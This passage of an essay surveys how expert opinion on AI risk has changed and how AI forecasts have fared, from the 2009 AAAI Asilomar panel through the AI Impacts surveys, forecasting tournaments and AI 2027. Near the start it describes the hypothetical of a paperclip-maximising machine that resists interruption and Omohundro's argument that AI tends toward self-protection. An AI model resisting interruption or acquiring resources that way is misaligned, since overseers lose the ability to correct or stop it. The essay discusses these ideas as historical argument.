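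Also in 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was about twenty, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) recounts that the institute first tried to build a safe superhuman AI and later switched to studying the dangers. In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In his best-known example, a machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible turns the whole planet into a paperclip factory, and resists anyone who interferes because an interruption would mean fewer paperclips. The example is similar to Wiener's bottle factory, but with a much more intelligent machine. In 2008 Steve Omohundro, a former professor of computer science, argued that machines with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because both help with nearly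 everything.

Most AI researchers paid little attention. Even Martin Rees, an astronomer who wrote a book about threats to civilisation, placed Vinge and the more cheerful Ray Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". Burden considers this scepticism reasonable, since nobody yet had a formal theory or experiments to support such grand claims. Rees later helped found a centre at Cambridge that studies risks including those from AI.

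A few people inside the field did worry. Shane Legg concluded his 2008 doctoral thesis by warning that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power. Two years later he co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

### The panel at Asilomar

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, including the chairs. They were eminent researchers such as Tom Mitchell, who had written a standard textbook on machine learning; Sebastian Thrun, whose driverless car had won a desert race in 2005; and Margaret Boden. Vinge, Bostrom and Yudkowsky were not members, and neither were Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who were then developing deep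 learning.

AAAI asked the panel to consider whether machines might match or surpass human intelligence, respond to concerns about losing control of them, and think about guidelines for research. Its instructions cited Good and Vinge. After several months of emails and phone calls, 19 members met on 21–22 February 2009 at Asilomar, which the chairs chose partly because the geneticists had met there in 1975.

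The panel had three subgroups. David McAllester led the one on the pace of progress and the control of intelligent machines, Milind Tambe led the one on shorter-term disruption, and David Waltz led the one on ethics and law, including who is liable when an autonomous system causes unforeseen harm.

The interim report *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, August 2009) described "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" and about a large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. McAllester's subgroup suggested telling people outside the field about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes", explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to shorter-term problems.

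The panel also recommended research that Wiener would have welcomed, into how to understand and verify everything a complex computer system might do, so that such systems would surprise people less often. Some members wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish its different kinds, which they thought would help show how likely each was.

Tambe's subgroup was more willing to prepare for trouble. It discussed how criminals and hostile governments might use AI for malware that could learn about its victims and secretly act against them. The chairs knew of no such attack, but the panel wanted research on defences before there was evidence of any. That was sensible, and the panel could have applied the same reasoning to loss of control.

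### What the panel's confidence rested on

Horvitz and Selman mainly attributed the lack of urgency to AI's "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", whereas the geneticists of 1975 had needed to act quickly. AI researchers openly admitted they found the pace a bit disappointing. Some members thought that only non-experts felt any urgency, and linked that urgency to Kurzweil's book about the singularity and a forthcoming film.

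Slow progress suggests that human-level AI will take a long time to arrive, but it gives little reason to expect people to keep control of it when it does. Good's argument was about what would happen at that point. Horvitz and Selman say the panel reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but they don't explain where it goes wrong. They also don't give a probability, a time period or a vote, or explain how the members arrived at "low likelihood".

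The panel could reasonably call a speculative scenario unlikely without giving a probability. Good had expected an intelligence explosion in 1978, and people who had seen such predictions fail had reason for some doubt. But if members still wanted research to define the intelligence explosion and estimate its likelihood, it was too early to advise the profession to reassure the public.

In 2009 the public heard about the panel's scepticism, but its members may have disagreed more than the summary suggests. McAllester has called it inevitable that machines will one day design better versions of themselves, and he considers this incredibly dangerous. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016) includes a slide of the panel's findings that lists "differences on concerns" about superintelligence. The slide also lists a warning to be ready for a jump in the competence of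 machine learning, which does not appear in the interim report. Horvitz may have been drawing on discussions that the report left out, or later events may have coloured his memory of the meeting.

A final report might have supplied the missing reasoning, but it seems never to have been published. Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012), reprinted in a book about the singularity, still describes the final report as not yet issued. AAAI's page on the panel has only the interim report and slides from a conference briefing. The reassurance may not have reached many people either. The press coverage listed in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* includes a July 2009 New York Times article headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

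The 2012 reprint included two comments. Vinge's was friendly, and he agreed with the panel that helping people and computers work together was important. Itamar Arel, a machine learning researcher, thought the report reflected the field's frustration at the lack of a breakthrough. He said one might still come in the near future, mentioned deep learning as a promising area, and warned that dismissing the more extreme scenarios might prove a historic mistake. That same year, a deep neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

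### Why opinion changed

Selman later explained the change of mood in an undated set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*. He probably wrote them in 2014 or early 2015, since he describes what had changed "5 years later" and mentions the Allen Institute for AI, which opened in 2014.

Selman recalls that the panel saw a need for careful study but no great urgency. The warnings had come from outside AI, and members found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". This is mostly fair, but Omohundro had been a computer science professor, and Vinge had taught the subject for years as well as writing science fiction. The interim report had attributed the radical views to "futurists and science-fiction authors", an odd description of a tradition that began with Turing, Wiener and Good.

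According to Selman, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds by the time of the slides, mainly because machines were starting to see and hear. For more than fifty years, researchers had written programs that could plan and reason, but someone had to describe the programs' surroundings to them. Selman remarks that even Thrun's prizewinning car had driven around "blind". Once computers could recognise what was in front of them, researchers could apply those decades of work on planning and reasoning to the real world.

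He adds that nobody had predicted the advance in deep learning. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power to work well. By the time these were available, many researchers had given up on neural networks. "Nobody" is a slight exaggeration, since Hinton and a few others had kept working on them and Arel had noticed. But it is true of most of the profession, and it undermines the panel's main reason for calm. In 2009, the researchers judged the future pace of AI from methods that were about to be overtaken. Physicists had made the same mistake about chain reactions just before the discovery of fission.

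Selman's explanation is only one participant's impression. He doesn't report a poll, and other things changed at the same time. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it. Some researchers may have started to worry, or become more willing to admit it, because famous people were talking about the subject. Familiarity with deep learning also didn't always produce concern. In 2015 Andrew Ng, who had been on the panel and had since led large deep learning projects at Google and Baidu, compared fear of evil AI to fear of overpopulation on Mars.

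The researchers' proposals changed less than their mood. Selman noted that they had not agreed on a response. The geneticists of 1975 had been able to contain dangerous experiments physically, but AI researchers would find it much harder to restrict a capability such as autonomous control, which self-driving cars and trading systems also need. He thought they might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones. More generally, he favoured safeguards inside AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or a separate program to monitor them as they ran. The panel had already asked for this kind of research in 2009, when hardly anyone thought it urgent.

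### Official opinion in 2016

Horvitz thought the panel had been worth repeating. GeekWire reports that he and his wife Mary gave Stanford enough money to run a series of studies for as long as the university exists. The organisers listed loss of control of AI systems among 18 topics for the project to consider. The first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), came out in September 2016 and found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Stone and colleagues also wrote that "no machines with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent have been developed", and that nobody was likely to develop any in the near future.

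These statements are hard to score because "imminent" and "near future" have no dates, and few serious critics were claiming otherwise. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who was worried about AI, agreed, in an email quoted on the website gotcha!, with the sentence about an imminent threat, but questioned whether the report was too optimistic. Bostrom expected human-level AI to come later than the researchers he had surveyed did. He and Russell wanted people to start preparing early because the problem of control might take a long time to solve.

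The physicist Max Tegmark objected to another of the report's claims, that superhuman robots were probably impossible. The claim went far beyond the study panel's question, which was how AI might affect a typical North American city over the next 15 years. Studying home robots and traffic in 2030 gave the panel little basis for judging what would be possible in 2100.

The Stanford report was not a fully independent check on the 2009 panel either. Five of its 17 authors had served on that panel, as had four of the seven members of the committee that oversaw the report.

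The following month, the Obama administration published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, called the Singularity Institute until 2013), reproduces the passages on long-term risk. The council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". It described the intelligence explosion fairly, including the possibility of human extinction, but concluded that such distant worries "should have little impact on current policy". Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) quoted that conclusion on the day of publication.

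Unlike the 2009 panel, the council gave an argument for its advice. It claimed that a government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the long-term fears were justified. Officials could prepare for speculative dangers by addressing existing security, privacy and safety problems and by paying for research on more advanced systems. This is a good argument for funding research, but it works less well for laws and regulators, which can take many years to set up. A government that expected general AI in ten years would have to start sooner than one that expected it in fifty.

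The council's certainty about timing was also hard to reconcile with its own evidence. It cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of human-level AI by 2040. Someone with that view would usually see a substantial chance of it arriving within twenty years. The council also cited *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), which concluded that expert judgement about when AI will arrive is generally poor.

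MIRI also quotes advice the White House received from the public and the profession. AAAI told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, and that recent successes at narrow tasks had misled people into thinking AI systems had general intelligence. But it also asked for a new discipline of AI safety engineering, and warned that machines were making decisions too fast and on too large a scale for people to monitor. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, another professional society, blamed "celebrity non-experts" for public fears, and thought broadly superhuman AI was decades away and might never come. The US Chamber of Commerce argued that fears of rogue AI depend on machines having a will of their own, almost exactly what Samuel had told Wiener in 1960.

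Other respondents wanted early work on control. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI asked for public funding to help AI systems learn what their users want, so that researchers would not have to react to serious problems later. Bostrom's institute proposed research on how to stop machines from resisting interruption or taking their goals too literally. The White House report discussed similar technical problems, and MIRI called the result "very promising". But Bill Hibbard, who had written a book about superintelligent machines in 2002, argued in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that officials still expected too little change and therefore made weak recommendations.

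The White House had also asked researchers how a government could tell that general AI was getting closer. They gave three kinds of answer:

- A single system would handle broader and less structured tasks. For example, a robot might do all the cleaning in a house as well as a person.
- One method would work in areas that had previously needed several different methods.
- Researchers would solve particular technical problems, above all how to apply what a system has learned in one area to another.

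This was an improvement on the 1972 Villa Serbelloni meeting, where nobody proposed a test. The second and third answers have held up well. Burden describes how language models once needed separate training for each task, whereas OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could add numbers, summarise text and write essays with the same network. The housecleaning robot has proved harder to build.

The council did not commit the government to any action when a milestone was reached. Less than four years before GPT-3 came out, President Obama told *Wired* that it would be prudent to think about such benchmarks, so that people could see general AI coming over three or five decades and a later generation could figure out what to do.

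### How well did the outsiders do?

The people who disagreed with the experts also made many mistakes. In the 2022 post *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel argued that people were relying too much on Yudkowsky, who by then considered it almost certain that AI would kill everyone. Garfinkel called Yudkowsky's forecasting record "at best fairly mixed" and gave several examples.

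| Yudkowsky's view | Objection | Reply from his defenders |
|---|---|---|
| In 1999 he expected a war with nanotechnology before 2015 | It did not happen | He was about 19 and later disowned the prediction |
| Around 2001 he expected his group to build superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | It did not happen | He called the date "only a guess" that depended on funding |
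| He was very confident that AI would advance in a sudden leap, in one place, without needing much computing power | The arguments for this had large gaps | A sudden leap is still plausible |
| He treated early arguments for AI risk as nearly conclusive | Others later found important gaps in them | They were good enough to establish the basic risk |
| He relied on mathematical arguments that a capable agent will act as if it is maximising something | The mathematics does not show that such an agent would be dangerous | He may have meant something more modest |

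Garfinkel described his examples as cherry-picked, because he had used the ones that came to mind and didn't want to claim that they were representative. Ord's examples of expert denials had the same weakness. One reader of Garfinkel's link post on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky had founded, asked why anyone would publish something they knew to be misleading. But Garfinkel thought that newcomers already knew about Yudkowsky's achievements and often hadn't heard about his failures, which would make a one-sided list more useful to them.

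Several readers pointed out that the clearest failures were more than twenty years old, and Yudkowsky regards most of what he wrote before 2002 as obsolete. Another reader answered that disowning a prediction doesn't remove it from one's record. Whether Yudkowsky learned from the mistake still matters, though, and people disagreed about whether he had. Garfinkel saw a continuing tendency towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He later conceded that he should have defended his conclusion about deference better and might drop the last example, but he stood by this criticism.

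Another reply was that people who open up a new subject are bound to make mistakes, while those with cleaner records have often avoided bold claims. On this view, readers should take Yudkowsky's ideas very seriously and adjust for his overconfidence. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was original, but did not think this made his probabilities reliable. Szilard, for example, was years ahead of others on the chain reaction but greatly overestimated how close Germany was to a bomb.

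The outsiders' work from around the time of the AAAI panel makes a fairer comparison than Yudkowsky's teenage forecasts. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) wrote that nobody could be confident of human-level AI within a few decades, but nobody could rule it out either, and they recommended planning for the possibility. Their reasons why AI might advance faster than before included enormous datasets and hardware that could run more demanding programs, both of which turned out to be essential to deep learning.

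The outsiders were less perceptive in suspecting that AI was "primarily a software problem" that faster computers would not solve. Most of the field agreed, as they noted, and this was one of its main mistakes. The computation used to train leading systems began to grow much faster around 2010, and Burden attributes much of deep learning's success to that growth. Still, the outsiders had allowed for more surprises than the panel had.

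The Singularity Institute also struggled to persuade people who shared its interest in advanced AI. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, Ben Goertzel accepted that such systems might threaten humanity's existence. But he objected to the institute's much stronger claim that anyone who built one without a proof of its safety would very probably destroy humanity, and complained that he could not find a clear argument for it anywhere. This suggests that academics had reasons to ignore the institute besides snobbery towards science fiction.

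### Dylan Matthews changes his mind

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference of effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. He was dismayed that so many of them were talking about AI when they could have been helping poor people and animals, and he criticised them in an article for Vox. Eleven years later, in his essay *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews calls it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong.

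He had relied on the argument from inaction. If AI were such a big deal, he had thought, computer scientists would be issuing joint statements as climate scientists do, and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He now thinks these institutions were worse at predicting the future than he had assumed, or less interested in trying. He also admits he was biased against anything that sounded like futurism, a bias he believes is common among academics.

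Matthews names three people he met there who went on to do influential work in AI. Chris Olah helped create the study of what happens inside neural networks, Amanda Askell shaped the character of Anthropic's Claude models, and Buck Shlegeris founded a safety research organisation. Matthews also cites more recent forecasts from the same community. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026, and Matthews puts the likely figure at $650–700 billion. He thinks two other forecasters, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, did very well for 2025, although they greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn.

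Matthews's evidence has its own selection effect, since he is more likely to remember people from 2015 who became successful. He also now works for the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has long funded research on AI risk. He does mention a counterexample, the Extropians, a group of technological optimists in the 1990s whose forecasts he thinks went badly wrong. Yudkowsky joined their discussions as a teenager, so they are part of the history of the community that Matthews praises.

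Despite these reservations, his main point holds. The people he met in 2015 were right to expect AI to improve quickly and matter enormously, when most institutions did not. But most of the successes he lists are forecasts of AI's capabilities and of investment in it. Yudkowsky and Bostrom also predicted that people would lose control of advanced AI, and good forecasts of investment are only weak evidence about that prediction.

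## How well have experts forecast AI progress since 2012?

Matthews judged forecasters largely by the successes he remembered. A fairer test is to ask a large group of experts for dates and probabilities, and later check every answer. Researchers have done this several times since deep learning took off in 2012.

Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The median respondent gave an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by about 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Respondents also put the chance that it would be bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three. But *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) points out that some respondents came from conferences on artificial general intelligence, and that these groups expected it soonest. People who go to such conferences presumably take the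 idea more seriously than most of their colleagues do.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, tried to avoid this selection effect by inviting everyone who had published at leading conferences. For its first survey, in 2016, it contacted 1,634 authors, and 352 replied. The survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), defined human-level AI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", a much stricter standard than doing well at most jobs.

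AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It published the latest results only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. It kept 1,580 of the replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

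| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of human-level AI | Even chance that machines could do every occupation | Median probability of human extinction or something as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

Each date in the table is the year in which an average of the respondents' forecast curves reaches a probability of 50%, not the forecast of a typical researcher. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers before averaging the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls, so a different analyst could get a different date from the same answers.

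Between 2016 and 2024, experts' expected wait for human-level AI fell from 45 years to 18. Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Forecasts had not clearly moved before that. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from late 2019, in which respondents gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2060. A small group who had also answered in 2016 moved their date later, from 2062 to 2076, though this could easily have been chance.

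If researchers use all the evidence they have, their next revision should be about as likely to move the forecast date later as earlier. Three revisions in the same direction are therefore a sign, though not a strong one, that AI researchers had been underestimating progress.

Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably also underrepresented in the results, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its names. The results may therefore be missing some of the people best placed to forecast AI progress.

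### The effect of wording

The fourth column of the table gives strong reason to doubt the third. AI Impacts also asked when machines could be built to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation, so the forecast date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. It was 77 years later in the 2016 responses and still 56 years later in the 2024 responses.

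In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one question or the other, so the gap between 2042 and 2098 does not mean that individual researchers contradicted themselves. Because the groups were similar, only the wording and the surrounding questions can explain such a large difference. The occupation question came after questions about particular jobs, which may have reminded people of everything a surgeon or a shop assistant does. It is hard to say which date is better, and either could be quoted as the view of AI researchers.

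Forecasts also depend on whether researchers are asked for a year or a probability. In his 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander gives an example about classifying images. Researchers asked to name the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of succeeding said 2020, while those asked to give a probability for 2026 also said 50%. Alexander suspects that many of them had never thought about these questions. Someone who has spent years teaching robot arms to assemble cars knows a lot about AI, but doesn't necessarily have a theory of when AI will match people at everything.

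*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) counts these wording effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. Another is that researchers who are optimistic about the field may be overrepresented.

Definitions can make it hard for researchers to agree on whether AGI already exists, and without that agreement nobody can score their forecasts of its arrival. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a survey of 103 researchers, run by the publication Cybernews in October 2026, that defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% of this small sample said AGI already existed, while 52% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

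### Which task forecasts came true?

AI Impacts also asked about narrower achievements that are easier to check, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. Alexander reviewed the 32 milestones from 2016. The researchers had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and he judged that it did so that year. By his count, six milestones came earlier than the median forecast and six later, and only one error fell outside the researchers' 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, but it had not.

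The researchers who answered in 2022 did much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than they expected and none came later. In eight of the nine cases, they had put the chance of success that early at below 10%. Some of these milestones had already been reached when they answered. A poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, but the median researcher in 2022 did not expect AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027.

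The researchers expected five further milestones to take between four and ten years, but Alexander's judges thought ChatGPT met them when it came out about three months after the survey closed. These forecasts are harder to excuse than the ones for milestones that had already been met, which might have seemed like trick questions because people don't expect a survey to ask about things that have already happened.

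He proposes that respondents pick a wait that sounds reasonable, such as five years for something fairly hard, regardless of the current year. If a milestone arrived in 2023, a forecast of "about seven years" would have been right in 2016 but about six years too late in 2022. The answers partly fit this explanation. Over the six years between the surveys, the expected date of a typical milestone slipped by three years. It would not have changed if researchers had stuck to their forecasts, and would have slipped by six years if they had only repeated the same interval.

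The grading is also inconsistent. Alexander's table for 2016 lists speech transcription and building a 3D scene from a video as achieved, but his table for 2022 lists both as not achieved. Without these two, the 2016 researchers' forecasts were too late for four milestones and too early for six, which makes the researchers look slightly optimistic.

Since he wrote, AI has reached mathematical milestones far sooner than the 2016 researchers expected. They thought AI would match the top competitors in the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest, in 2051. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student had scored 90. The 2022 researchers had forecast 2027, which was much closer.

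### Forecasting benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a score, so it leaves less room for argument about whether a forecast came true. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid forecasters at the company Hypermind to predict the best scores on several benchmarks over the next four years. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including law and medicine.

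When the forecasts were made, the best model solved 6.9% of the MATH problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt, who had helped create the benchmark, was surprised that they expected such rapid progress. But a Google model reached 50.3% in June 2022, almost the level they had predicted for three years later. On MMLU, they expected 57.1% for the same month, and the best model scored 67.5%. Progress at recognising images altered to fool the model, however, was slower than they expected.

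The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, ran a larger tournament between June and October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists, some in AI and others in fields such as nuclear weapons and pandemics. They forecast developments over the next few years and the risk of human extinction by 2100, debated in teams, and could revise their answers. In 2025 the institute compared the short-term forecasts with what had happened. This table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI systems achieved by the summer of 2025.

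| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, with 35 points out of 42. The median specialist had expected this in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035. On the Brier scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), a forecast of 2.3% for something that happens scores 0.95, and a forecast of 8.6% scores 0.84.

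The specialists did better on all four questions, but the questions were closely related. Someone who underestimates how fast language models will improve will probably be wrong about mathematics, general knowledge and reading all at once. Across all the subjects in the tournament, the institute found no clear difference in accuracy between specialists and superforecasters. The participants expected too much progress in removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology.

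Superforecasters' general skill did not make up for knowing less about AI in 2022, when the field was about to change quickly. They may have relied on base rates from a slower period. Using base rates is usually a good habit, and is part of why they do well on questions about elections and wars.

Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast events and are scored, offers some evidence on whether AI is unusually hard to predict. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions there, 56 of them about AI. The forecaster Vasco Grilo compared the site's predictions with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula based only on how often something has happened before. If an event has occurred in three of the last ten years, the rule puts its probability next year at (3 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 33%. Metaculus beat this rule on AI questions, but its margin was only about 70% as large as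 on questions in general. The AI questions may simply have been harder.

The site's users have been much less steady about when AGI will arrive. On one popular question, their forecast moved from 2055 to 2033 after OpenAI published GPT-3, then about 15 years later for no obvious reason, then earlier again in April 2022, when Google published results from a larger model. Those results mostly confirmed what many people already believed about the benefits of scale.

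### The forecasts of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Since the forecasting failures of 2022, its superforecasters have become less cautious than its experts about at least one measure of AI progress.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how long the software tasks that a model can complete would take a skilled person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, gives forecasts of when a model will succeed at eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2037.

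The panel also predicted how long a task AI would be able to complete at this success rate by the end of 2026. The median forecast in each of the three groups was between 3 and 3.5 hours, compared with 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, which made the 1.5-hour figure out of date.

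The experts also seem to have underestimated progress on programming contests. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, another of the institute's 2026 surveys, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro that year. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has already scored 33% on one set of them. A score on a different set might be lower, but the institute thinks its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

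Some of the panel's results are easy to misread. The institute at first reported that experts gave a 23% probability to a scenario of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. It had asked them what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. The institute corrected the wording after a critic who writes as titotal objected, according to a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

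The two questions can have very different answers. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate would still answer 23% if she expected 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. Asking about the panel's future opinion makes it possible to score a vague scenario, but the answer is no longer the probability of that scenario.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, reports that it has become very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are sure will stay out of AI's reach for long.

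### Cars, radiologists and jobs

By contrast, forecasters have often overestimated how soon AI would be put to use outside tests. In 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the taxi company Lyft, wrote that driverless cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years, and that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road the following year. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020. By 2025 it was giving over 250,000 paid rides a week, but it operated in only a few cities, and most other people still drove themselves.

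Geoffrey Hinton's best-known mistake is harder to attribute to commercial interest than the forecasts of Zimmer and Musk, who had products to sell. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and had been thinking only of analysing images.

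AI has become good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists also decide which scans to order, discuss results with other doctors and perform procedures. Suppose that reading scans takes 40% of a radiologist's time and AI halves that time. This frees only a fifth of the working week, which can easily be filled if doctors order more scans. Hospitals must also decide who is responsible for a missed tumour, and a program that does well on one hospital's images may do worse on another's.

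*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, lists prominent public predictions about AI. The site had settled five of them by September 2026, and only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal had come true. Three of the four failures were about work: Hinton's prediction, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and OpenAI's Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The fourth was Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site names no author and deliberately chooses attention-getting predictions, so its 20% success rate should not serve as a base rate.

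Cotra and Wildeford underestimated AI companies' revenue, although some other economic forecasts were too optimistic. Revenue tracks benchmark scores more closely than employment does, because a company can buy millions of subscriptions in the same year that a model improves, while reorganising a hospital or dismissing its staff takes longer.

Forecasters disagree about what AI will be able to do and what effects it will have. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026) reports a survey of American adults and staff at Anthropic, which ran the survey. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their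 own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This suggests that the two groups disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do.

Staff at an AI company see new models early, but their careers depend on those models succeeding. Software is unusually easy for AI to write and check, so their jobs may be a poor guide to other people's. Economists have mostly been sceptical that AI is destroying jobs, but are now taking the possibility more seriously. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) reports a survey in which experts thought that the fastest AI progress could raise American growth to rates not seen since the Second World War, while fewer people would work. It will take years to find out whether this is another forecast like Hinton's.

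### AI 2027

In April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which companies use AI to speed up AI research and develop superhuman systems within a few years. Unlike most dramatic forecasts, it made many near-term predictions that anyone could check.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland published in February 2026, estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. At that rate, developments that the scenario fits into two years would take about three. Kokotajlo and Lifland were grading their own work, but they reported an error that made their work look worse, which gives their estimate some credibility. The scenario overestimated the pace of progress in 2025, while the panels of ordinary experts mostly underestimated it.

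By November, Kokotajlo had changed his mind again, saying that an intelligence explosion now seemed likely in 2027 "after all" (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). The most influential new evidence was a METR report of 5 November, which four researchers wrote after 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models.

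Outsiders can't check this finding properly because Anthropic removed the most important data from the published report, saying competitors could use it. One sceptic complained that the report was "missing too much", and Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence. The finding is also based on test scores, which have risen much faster than AI's effects on most jobs. It makes the scenario more plausible than it looked in February, but the forecast for 2027 has not yet come true or failed.

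### Can good forecasters predict a catastrophe?

Researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction have been more consistent than their estimates of dates. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace responds to the criticism that the extinction result depends on a single odd question. AI Impacts worded the question four ways in 2023, and the median answer was 5% for three wordings and 10% for the other. In 2024, about half of the researchers gave at least 10%, according to Portfolio.

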